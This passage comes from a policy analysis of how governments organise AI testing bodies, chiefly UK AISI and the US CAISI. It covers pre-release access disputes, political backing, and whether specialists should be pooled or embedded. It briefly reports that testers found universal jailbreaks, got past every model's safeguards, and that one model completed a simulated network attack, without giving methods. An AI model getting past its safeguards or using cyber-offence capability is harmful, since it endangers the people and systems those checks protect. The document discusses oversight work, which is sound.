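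The institute belonged to the executive and its main audience was ministers, which made it less accessible to Parliament. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had received no confirmation until that week. The government was moving the institute to the Cabinet Office in July, and Parliament doesn't sit for most of August, so the delay may have been due to disorganisation rather than reluctance.

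### What its findings have changed

UK AISI has an excellent reputation. British ministers routinely call it world-leading, and Transformer judges that it has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington. Its reputation helps it get access and recruit staff, but is a poor measure of whether AISI has changed decisions.

The strongest evidence concerns developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Listing a vulnerability doesn't mean it was fixed, but in September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI separately described changes they had made after tests by the British and American institutes. Anthropic said the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, and that it had restructured its safeguards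 instead of patching the single flaw. Both accounts come from companies that benefit from seeming responsive, but they name specific problems and fixes.

British ministers have made the broader claim that the institute's work makes models safer in general. The institute's trends report gives this claim some support. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly 40 times as long, although they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But concerns about criminals, regulators and customers also gave developers reasons to improve safeguards. Nobody has compared models that the institute tested with similar models that it did not, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

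There is less evidence of effects on policy. The best example is from April 2026, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos before most people had access to it. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Within days of the result, on 15 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, published an open letter to business leaders that quoted the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Kendall told boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and directed them to the NCSC's services, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

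The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We've taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, but he did not say what the action was. The article also reports that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the NCSC were about to discuss Mythos with the financial sector. That meeting might have happened without the institute, since the American treasury secretary had already summoned the heads of large banks that week.

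No binding British rule uses the institute's tests. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the ministry in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In a January 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. The institute did not get such a law even though it sits in the ministry that would have written it. Its staff may have argued for one privately and lost, or they may have preferred voluntary access to conflict with developers.

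The institute may come closer to rule-making now that it has left the ministry. On the day Andy Burnham quoted to MPs from the institute's letter to him, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the institute wrote to him, so this sudden attention to AI risk had more than one source.

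### The access dispute of 2026

For most of the institute's history, developers shared their unreleased models with it voluntarily. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a few organisations to receive both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies get free testing from people with access to secret intelligence about attackers, and the government's involvement reassures customers.

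The first refusal became public in September, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on the first of the month without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, based on Financial Times reporting, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. It also says that similar American organisations got access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

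Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled out his institute. He also stressed that the institute could still test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. The letter is accurate and reassuring, but it leaves open whether Anthropic would refuse access again, which was the question that mattered most to MPs.

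On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked to review new models before the institute saw them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An unnamed American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

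Bloomberg called this a change of policy, which is hard to reconcile with the American official's account. Both could be right if Washington had always reviewed models first but had previously finished in time for the British to test before release. That would explain why the institute got GPT-6 Astra. It is also unclear whether the request caused the Mythos 5.1 refusal. Some news reports say it did, but Anthropic gave no public reason, and the request became public three weeks after that model's release.

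Narayan announced the renewed testing on 12 October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says The Telegraph had already reported that Washington reversed course after he lobbied it. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had already announced Argon, so testing it in October doesn't show that the institute had regained access before launch. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* says the institute had regained pre-launch access to major American models in general, but no British statement lists which models it received or when.

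The dispute is weak evidence against placing testers in a ministry, because the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office before the dispute began and its access agreements were voluntary in both places. If the Telegraph is right about the lobbying, the dispute is modest evidence for keeping testers close to a politician, because a Cabinet minister could raise the matter with the White House more easily than a scientist or the head of a distant agency could.

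### Would legal powers have helped?

Suppose Parliament had passed a law in 2025 requiring developers to give UK AISI any advanced model before offering it to British customers, and companies that refused could face a fine or a ban on sales. The law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone outside the United States. Criminals or a foreign state might still steal such a model and use it against British targets.

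The law might have helped with Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, if the companies planned to sell them in Britain. The White House reportedly made a request, not an order, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with both governments can more easily decline a request if it can point to a legal duty. With the law in place, British testers would not have had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

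But the US government can turn a request into an order. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users from both. An American company under such an order could obey both governments only by keeping its model out of Britain. British ministers would then have to either waive the testing requirement or leave British businesses without a product their American competitors had. The EU's powers over models have the same weakness, although staying out of its larger market would cost a developer more.

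Google is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British law can apply directly to its offices and staff, whatever it sells and to whom. But a strict law that applied mainly to DeepMind, the one leading developer based in Britain, would give the company a reason to move its most sensitive work abroad.

Narayan's October speech did not propose such a law, but he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack. A hospital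 could report that an AI agent broke into its network, but probably only the developer would know how the agent behaved in testing.

Parliament could also require ministers to tell MPs, in confidence if necessary, whenever a developer refuses the institute a model. No foreign order could block this duty, because it would fall on the government itself. In September MPs had to piece together the loss of Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper report and de Zoete's letter.

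## What happens when specialists work at the centre of government?

A ministry's AI specialists can warn their own minister, but an AI system that breaks into computer networks is also a problem for the ministries in charge of hospitals, power grids and armed forces. Usually only the head of government can make all of them act. A central unit lets specialists advise the president or prime minister directly and draw on that leader's authority across ministries.

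A unit that depends on one leader's interest can be shut down when that interest fades. From 1957, American presidents had a committee of outside scientists with direct access to the White House. In 1970 one of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted to fund. Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office in 1973, and historians usually connect the decision with disputes like this one. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a replacement, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The law has kept the office open, but presidents don't have to use it, and Donald Trump left it without a director for almost two years of his first term.

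The longest record of technical specialists working at the centre of government comes from digital teams, which governments set up in the 2010s to improve their websites and computer systems. Central units like these are a long way from the daily work they try to change. Their staff may know how to build a good website without knowing how a farm inspector measures a field.

### Britain's Government Digital Service

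The Government Digital Service (GDS) began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. The internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox had advised ministers to put one official in charge of all government websites and the spending on them. GDS hired programmers and designers under Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at The Guardian. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for GDS, wanted to cut the cost of government computing. In October 2012 GDS launched GOV.UK, a single website that replaced hundreds of separate ones within about two years.

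GDS could also block technology spending. Ministries needed the Cabinet Office's approval to spend more than £5 million on technology or more than £100,000 on a digital service, and GDS staff examined the requests. Maude had the formal authority, but a minister can't read every software contract, so his specialists probably had much of the real authority.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Digital transformation in government* (2017) that these controls had helped to reduce spending by about £1.3 billion over five years. This figure depends on what ministries would otherwise have spent, and it may be too high because a ministry that expects a cut has a reason to ask for too much. But the auditors thought the controls had changed how ministries bought technology.

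In 2015 the same auditors had described the failure of a new online system for paying subsidies to farmers. It worked so badly that farmers had to go back to paper forms, and its cost rose by 40% to £215 million. The farm ministry and its payments agency shared the blame, but the auditors criticised GDS for pushing the project towards a more ambitious design and then failing to give it steady support. GDS could shape the project because its approval was needed, but it did not have to run the system afterwards.

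GDS had even less success when it needed ministries to adopt its products. It built Verify, a way for people to prove their identity online, and expected 25 million users by 2020. By February 2019 Verify had 3.6 million users, and 19 government services used it, compared with the 46 planned, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019). The tax authority kept its own login system. GDS could use its veto over spending to block a ministry's project, but the veto was much less useful for persuading a ministry to depend on a GDS product.

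Maude left his post in May 2015, and Bracken and several senior colleagues left later that year. The Treasury promised GDS £450 million over four years that November, but the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded in 2019 that the government's digital programme had lost momentum, and witnesses blamed the loss of Maude's leadership. The committee relied on testimony, some of it from people who had worked with him. Still, the approval rules had outlasted Maude, so they alone can't explain GDS's early strength. A refusal to approve spending lasts only if a minister will defend it when a more senior colleague complains.

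In 2021 the government gave the spending controls to a new Central Digital and Data Office. It moved the Office and GDS to the technology ministry in July 2024 and merged them six months later under the GDS name. That ministry lasted only until 2026, which is too short to show whether GDS lost authority by leaving the centre.

### American teams that worked by invitation

The US Digital Service started in the White House budget office in August 2014, after HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, failed at launch and outside engineers helped repair it. The team had the President's support, but it mostly worked where an agency asked for help or had little choice because of a crisis.

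A second team, 18F, began the same year in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. This put it outside the centre, as a shared service that charged agencies for its work.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed managers who had used the two teams and reported in 2016 that most were satisfied. It also wanted both teams to measure their results better. The survey is weak evidence of influence across government because it left out agencies that didn't want help. 18F also failed to cover its costs through fees. Its host agency's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost almost $32 million since its launch, because it had overestimated its income, hired quickly and let staff spend much of their time on work no client paid for.

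Britain moved its websites to one place and the United States didn't, probably in part because GDS could veto spending while the American teams had to wait for an invitation. But the American government is much larger, and its agencies get their money and many of their duties directly from Congress, so they are better protected from a White House team than a British ministry is from the Cabinet Office. British ministers also cared more about this particular goal.

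A better test of political backing came in January 2025, when President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting campaign associated with Elon Musk. The team stayed in the Executive Office of the President but left the budget office and now reported to the White House chief of staff. Although its formal position had barely changed, it no longer had to wait for agencies to invite it in, because Trump ordered them to give it full access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

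The original specialists gained little from this. The new leadership dismissed dozens of them in February 2025, and 21 others resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. The administration closed 18F on 1 March. Musk left the government that spring, and in November Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

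AI testers can't apply these lessons directly, because GDS's veto covered ministries and would not have bound a company such as OpenAI. The digital teams' experience is more relevant after a test, when a central unit has found a danger and wants the health or energy ministry to prepare for it. The unit will need a minister's support for as long as the preparations take, and somebody in the ministry who knows the systems at risk.

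### CAISI under the Commerce Department

The Biden administration put CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in NIST, far from the centre of government. NIST publishes standards that companies mostly adopt voluntarily. It can't punish a company, so developers had less to fear from showing it an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024.

The institute survived the change of president. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick welcomed the result. The institute's freedom to publish suited its political superiors at that stage, so that freedom had not yet been tested.

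In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after realising he had worked there. Neither outlet names an official who gave that reason. The White House could evidently remove the head of a small unit two levels down in another department, so NIST's reputation for neutrality gave him little protection.

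His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been advising the deputy commerce secretary. He was a much safer choice politically, so his appointment is a useful test of whether CAISI's trouble was simply its choice of director.

In June, the Commerce Department formally took the decision on export restrictions for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence.

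Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened, and that CAISI was also peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

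Much of this account relies on unnamed sources or other outlets' reporting, and Transformer hedges the claim that CAISI had tested the model. Nobody has published what CAISI recommended, if it recommended anything. Its tests may have settled some factual questions before senior officials began arguing, but no decision is known to have changed because of its work. Being part of the department that signed the restrictions didn't help CAISI, because other people held the real authority over the decision and the department's authority was only formal.

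Transformer reports, without naming a source, that the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The Associated Press separately confirms that publication has ended. Until then, a finding that senior officials ignored could still have reached Congress and the public, but CAISI has since had to rely on persuading those officials in private.

Fall resigned on 20 July, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure on the record. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the administration sent an interim director into the year's most important dispute about AI models. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

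### The Super Intelligence Force and the informal reporting line

On 4 October that year, President Trump announced a different group at the centre, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it.

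None of these members comes from the Commerce Department. Unlike CAISI, the Force has access to the President and members who run large organisations. It would need testers from CAISI, the intelligence agencies or elsewhere to find out what a new model can do. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. That report may show whether the Force uses CAISI's work.

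Eight days later The Information published its story about moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would be managed by Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a Reuters summary, the story drew on two unnamed officials. One, from the White House, complained about coordination with Commerce. The other, a senior Commerce official, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI. Each account favours the speaker's own side. The invitation would date from about April, when the White House removed Burns, so Lutnick may have been offering to share a unit he could no longer control alone.

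*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) followed on 8 November with a report of an informal reporting line. It relies on two unnamed former officials and doesn't say which White House office is involved. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISI. Two news organisations, apparently with different sources, have described a similar change, so something of the kind probably happened. It is still unknown whether the three officials moved.

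### More prominence, or findings bent to politics?

Supporters of the new arrangement can point to June, when CAISI had technical knowledge and a minister with formal power, but the people making the decision were in the White House. An official who works for Kratsios is more likely to be present when they next decide about a model. She may also learn earlier what they want to know, and can then run a test to find out.

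Closeness to the centre of government might also bring more money. The White House can ask Congress for a larger budget, and CAISI already has a loan from a federal technology fund on top of its regular $10 million a year. But Congress decides the regular budget, so prominence inside the administration doesn't guarantee an increase. No published account since November mentions one.

Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. The fear is still reasonable, because the administration removed one director and ended publication while CAISI still answered to Commerce. White House officials already had influence over CAISI, and an informal line would mostly make that influence easier to use.

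The main danger may be political influence over what specialists test, when they test it and how they report it, rather than direct changes to their results. A White House official could ask CAISI to test a Chinese model first, to leave a politically awkward question for later, or to give its conclusions orally. Each request could have an innocent reason, and none would require a scientist to write anything false. Because the line to the White House is informal, there may be no record of who asked for what. Congress could also find it harder to get answers, since presidents often claim that advice from their own staff is confidential.

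The two readings are compatible. CAISI could get the President's security advisers to listen to its findings on cyber attacks, which worry them, and still lose its freedom to report on companies the White House wants to help. The best way for outsiders to check would be to look at what CAISI publishes. If it again released reports on named models, including unflattering ones about American companies, they would have good reason to doubt the critics. Until it does, they cannot tell whether a finding has been suppressed or classified.

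Cairncross, one of the White House officials who was supposed to oversee CAISI, has already left. His departure became public on 19 November. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he wanted to give the President time to confirm a successor before Democrats took control of the Senate in January. But an unnamed person cited in a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, says that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff. A White House official confirmed only the departure, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

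Cairncross had carried out the June executive order on access to unreleased models, and he had clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how far to increase oversight. His acting successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer. She has much more experience of cyber security than he does, so CAISI's testers might find her easier to work with. But nobody has said whether she inherited his role in managing them. An informal understanding between a minister and two officials can lapse when one of them leaves, unlike duties written into a post, which pass to the successor. Miller has also replaced Wiles, to whom the Super Intelligence Force originally reported, so the Force had a new superior within two months of its creation.

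In the newest public step, members of the Force met on 3 December with the companies that signed the President's voluntary accord on AI. The companies agreed to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention a role for CAISI, although judging whether a company's controls work is similar to what CAISI's testers do.

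### Why UK AISI has more influence than CAISI

Transformer's judgement that UK AISI has the greater influence dates from the summer of 2026, shortly before Fall resigned. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also pays for AI safety work.) The institutes differed in several ways at once:

| Summer 2026 | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
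| Host | NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department | A directorate of the technology ministry, about to move to the Cabinet Office |
| Powers over developers | None | None |
| Funding | About $15 million a year, including the loan | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Reports on named models | Stopped in June | Continued |
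| Known personal link to the head of government | None | Its chief technology officer also advised the Prime Minister |

(The Associated Press gives the British budget as eight times CAISI's rather than six. It leaves out the loan, and both ratios put the British figure at roughly $80–90 million.)

Money helps explain the difference in output between UK AISI and CAISI, because a larger team can spend longer attacking each model. The developers' safety documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none from CAISI, though some of CAISI's findings may be classified, so the documents could understate its work. CAISI also has respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Money doesn't explain the events of June, when CAISI apparently had test results in time but senior officials still settled the matter among themselves, and a second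 team of testers would not have changed who made the decision.

Personal links are an explanation that fits those events better. Jade Leung could take a British finding to the Prime Minister, while Fall had to go through a Commerce Department that was losing the argument. But links can also do harm, as Burns's past at Anthropic did to him. Links are also partly a result of influence, because a prime minister who already values an institute is more likely to choose an adviser from it. Transformer cites Leung's second post as a sign of the institute's standing.

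Political backing probably explains more of the difference between the British and American institutes than any other factor. Rishi Sunak founded UK AISI, his Labour successors kept it, and Andy Burnham brought it to the centre of government. In Washington, the White House removed a director and the administration ended publication. Political backing tends to bring money and personal links, so the explanations overlap. Backing may also be less politically risky for British ministers, because most of the companies UK AISI tests are American and a bad result rarely embarrasses a British employer. An American president who publicises a dangerous flaw may hurt an American company whose chief executive can contact him directly.

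Formal placement explains the least about why UK AISI had a better reputation than CAISI. When Transformer compared them, both belonged to ministries responsible for technology or business. UK AISI had fewer layers above it, since CAISI reported through the head of NIST, and that may have helped a little. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office only later, so the move can't have caused its better reputation.

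## Should specialists be pooled in one team or spread across agencies?

UK AISI and CAISI each keep their testers together, but other public bodies make many of the decisions that require knowledge of AI. For example, a medicines regulator has to judge diagnostic software, and a financial regulator an AI agent that trades for a bank. A government with few specialists can keep them in one team and lend them out, or give some to each body that needs them. This choice is separate from where the specialists sit, since a regulator, a ministry or a central unit could do either.

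**Pooled specialists** work in one unit under a head of their own profession. **Embedded specialists** belong to the team that makes policy or runs cases, and that team's manager assigns and assesses their work. In a hybrid arrangement, a central unit reviews the work of embedded specialists. Most of the evidence on these arrangements is from studies of government economists, and the terms used in those studies are "functional" organisation for pooling and "divisional" organisation for embedding.

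### Twelve specialists and six regulators

Suppose a government can afford twelve AI specialists and six regulators want them. A thorough examination of an AI system takes 60 person-days, and at most six people can usefully share the work. Specialists from a pool need five days to learn a regulator's rules and industry before they start, but a colleague who already works there can cut this to two days by briefing them. Each specialist is away on 15% of working days. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-offs.

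| | Two in each regulator | One pool of twelve | One in each regulator, six in a central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thorough examination | 30 days | 15 days | 12 days |
| A small question (two person-days) | 1 day | 6 days | 2 days |
| Six separate examinations at once | 30 days | 35 days | 32 days |
| Days when at least one regulator has no specialist of its own at work | 13% | All | 62% |

The pool is faster for jobs of more than 15 person-days and slower for smaller ones. It loses this advantage when every regulator needs help at once, because each then gets two people who still have to learn the subject. Somebody also has to decide which regulators wait when the pool is busy, whereas a regulator with its own specialists doesn't have to ask for them.

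The table leaves out the duplicated work on AI models that a pool can avoid. Developers sell general-purpose models to hospitals, banks and schools, so all six regulators may be worried about the same model. If 40 of each regulator's 60 person-days go on questions that all six share, the pool can answer those once and spend 20 person-days on each regulator's own questions. This would cut the total from 360 person-days to 160, and the pool would finish in about 22 days.

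The pool also covers absences better. At least eight of its twelve members will be at work on about 98% of days. If a specialist resigns and takes six months to replace, the pool loses a twelfth of its expertise during that time, whereas a regulator with embedded specialists would lose half.

Depth of expertise is harder to quantify. Two specialists in an agency can't be expert in cyber attacks, biological weapons, the behaviour of AI agents and statistics, but a pool could have three people for each. An embedded specialist, though, learns things that someone visiting from the pool would miss, such as which machines a hospital can't switch off or what evidence the regulator's lawyers need.

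### Economists and lawyers in competition agencies

Competition agencies have tried both arrangements, because their cases need economists as well as lawyers. Luke Froeb, Paul Pautler and Lars-Hendrik Röller, who had all worked as economists in such agencies, concluded that pooling produces better economic analysis, but that the analysis may miss the legal question and is harder to communicate to the people who decide. Embedding makes decisions faster but lowers the quality of the analysis, and less information reaches the top, according to Klein's (2008) summary in *The Economics of Organizing Economists*.

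Information gets lost when a shared manager settles disagreements between specialists and their colleagues. If an embedded economist thinks a case is weak and the lawyers think it is strong, their manager picks a side and sends up one recommendation, and the head of the agency may never learn that they disagreed. If the economists have their own office, its head can send up a separate memo, so the agency head sees both views.

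The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, tried embedding specialists in the 1950s. Its chairman, Edward Howrey, moved the economists who worked on mergers into the investigations bureau, where lawyers supervised them. *Organizational Form and Enforcement Innovation* (Froeb, Kobayashi and Yun, 2023) repeats an earlier article's verdict that the economists' influence was at its lowest during the six years this arrangement lasted. The economists had less friction with the lawyers but could no longer occasionally act as devil's advocate.

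Froeb and Kobayashi both used to run the FTC's separate economics bureau, so one would expect them to favour it. Jessica Rich, a former FTC manager whom they quote, thought the bureau spent far too much time giving opinions on every matter in the agency. Both sides could be describing the same behaviour, since an economist who questions a weak case improves the decision but, from the lawyers' point of view, also delays it.

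Froeb and colleagues add that a separate office is better placed to develop new methods. Economists at the American competition agencies helped develop ways of predicting a merger's effects, partly because they did research alongside their cases. AI testers probably need research time even more, since their methods go out of date faster. But pooling doesn't guarantee that time. The share of time FTC economists recorded as research fell between 2010 and 2014, even though they had their own bureau, and Froeb and colleagues report that casework usually takes priority when the two compete.

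### Ellig's report on agency economists

The broadest study, *Agency Economists* (Ellig 2019), covers economists who estimate the costs and benefits of proposed American regulations. It combines a review of theory and earlier research with three case studies, a statistical study and new interviews. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, commissioned it from Jerry Ellig, who also scored the SEC's economic analysis.

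Jerry Ellig interviewed 15 senior economists and 10 senior officials who weren't economists. The six executive agencies he covered issue about 90% of major regulations, according to *Jerry Ellig Response to Comments of Peter Strauss on Ellig Study*. He also spoke to people at two independent agencies. The interviews were consistent with the theory that agencies often have to trade off the quality and objectivity of analysis against how much decision-makers use it. Economists in an earlier set of interviews described supervisors who changed an analysis to support a decision they had already made.

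Ellig and Catherine Konieczny's statistical study covered 229 economically significant regulations from 15 executive departments between 2000 and 2013. Two other groups of researchers had already scored the economic analysis behind each regulation, using criteria based on White House guidance. Ellig and Konieczny compared agencies that pooled their economists with agencies that kept them in the offices that wrote the rules, controlling for factors including the number of economists, the regulatory workload and legal deadlines.

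Pooled economists tended to produce better analysis. Ellig and Konieczny reported in Good Authority that they found no statistical support for the idea that pooling reduced economists' influence. But influence is hard to measure, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest loss.

The finding about quality also needs some caution. Agencies chose how to organise their economists, and an agency whose leaders care about economics may both pool them and demand better work. The scores measure how well an analysis followed official guidance, not whether its forecasts came true. And Ellig had been chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) while it was planning to pool its own economists.

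The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Good Authority uses the Environmental Protection Agency as an example of embedding because its programme offices employ the economists who write most of the analyses. ACUS calls the same agency a hybrid because it also has a central economics office that reviews those analyses. Perry, in *Comments on Final Report on Agency Economists*, objected that real agencies are more complex than the three types, and that the label depends on who is applying it. For instance, an economics office inside the workplace safety agency might look pooled to that agency and embedded to the Labor Department above it.

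Peter Strauss, a professor of administrative law, complained that the report ignored how economists work with other scientists. Ellig replied that ACUS had not asked him to study this. AI testers may be more like those other scientists than like economists. An economist usually comments on a rule that others have drafted, so a regulator can sideline the economist and still write the rule. A tester finds out what an AI system does before anyone can draft a rule, and without that work the regulator may not know what the rule should cover.

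GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agency Economists* (2019), the summary of Ellig's report, recommends remedies for the weaknesses of pooling economists. Economists should join a rule's drafting team at the start and make their own recommendations to senior officials, and the head of their office should have to approve regulatory actions. Where agencies embed economists, other economists should manage them, and a central office should be able to object to particular rules.

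In December 2019 ACUS adopted most of this advice but dropped the sign-off, the strongest of the remedies. ACUS's *Agency Economists* (2019) recommends only that the head of the economics office have some way to raise concerns with the agency's head. It also does not favor any of the three structures.

Hybrids don't remove the problem either. An economist in a programme office who thinks the office's analysis is wrong could warn the central reviewers, but her own manager appraises her performance. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Economic Analysis by Reorganizing Agencies’ Economists* (2020) describes this as a career disincentive. An embedded AI tester would have the same reason to keep quiet unless someone outside the office also assessed her work.

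### The FCC before and after December 2018

The FCC regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. Before 2018 it had about 60 economists, 600 lawyers and 300 engineers. It spread most of the economists among bureaus for particular industries, where lawyers usually managed them. The larger bureaus had chief economists, but the other economists there didn't report to them.

In April 2017 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, said that economists worked in isolation and that the agency often consulted them too late. A working group of four economists and three lawyers held 80 interviews inside and outside the agency before proposing a new Office of Economics and Analytics. The commissioners voted for it in January 2018. Moving about 100 employees took most of the year, and the office opened in December.

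Ellig, Leighton and McHenry (2025), in *Reorganization of Economists at the FCC*, describe what changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where economists worked | Mostly in industry bureaus | Almost all in one office |
| Who managed them | Mostly lawyers | Mostly economists |
| Rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more | Little use of cost-benefit analysis | The office must prepare a cost-benefit analysis |
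| Other rules | No systematic role for economists | The office reviews each one before its release |
| Other items that need a vote | No systematic role for economists | The office reviews them, at first without exception |

The office can only advise. In a memo on the front of each item, it tells the commissioners whether the item raises important economic issues and whether it thinks the draft deals with them properly. The commissioners can ignore the economists' objection, but they will probably have seen it, whereas under the old arrangement a bureau could leave it out of the file.

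Reviewing every item was inefficient, because the FCC's commissioners may vote on two dozen in a month and some, such as a fine for an unlit radio tower, involve no economics. But only economists could reliably say which items involved economics, and other FCC staff were sometimes surprised to learn that their work raised an economic question. In 2019 the office and the bureaus agreed on a quicker review for routine items. An earlier version of the paper by Ellig and colleagues lists examples, including simpler exam procedures for amateur radio licences and a refusal, on security grounds, to let China Mobile offer international services.

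The FCC also tried to keep the advantages of embedding economists in its bureaus. Economists who knew an industry generally kept working on it from the new office. The working group had wanted the bureaus' chief economists to stay in place as go-betweens, but the FCC made them managers in the new office, partly to avoid disputes between two sets of economists. The new office also copied the bureaus' hierarchy so that each official had an obvious counterpart to call.

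Ellig and colleagues think the FCC's 2018 reorganisation gave economists more freedom and made sure commissioners heard them. One economist said, "Now I'm much freer to speak my own mind." But Ellig and colleagues had all taken part in the reorganisation or worked at the agency, and one of them, McHenry, ran the new office. They don't compare the quality of analysis before and after 2018, or count decisions that changed because of a memo, and they call the reorganisation a bet on future benefits.

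The case is therefore good evidence about how to guarantee that pooled specialists are heard, but poor evidence about whether pooling improves decisions. The FCC also pooled its economists and gave them the right to send memos to the commissioners at the same time. It could have given embedded economists the same right, and nobody knows how much of the benefit that right alone would have brought. The SEC had improved its economic analysis after a court defeat by involving economists in rule-writing from the start, so some of the benefit probably comes from early involvement rather than pooling.

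### When several regulators have to act alike

Pooling specialists improves what regulators know, but it doesn't make them act together. If a medicines regulator and a financial regulator both have to judge the same AI model, each could set its own test, or a central body could set one for both. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies this choice with a model of a company with two divisions.

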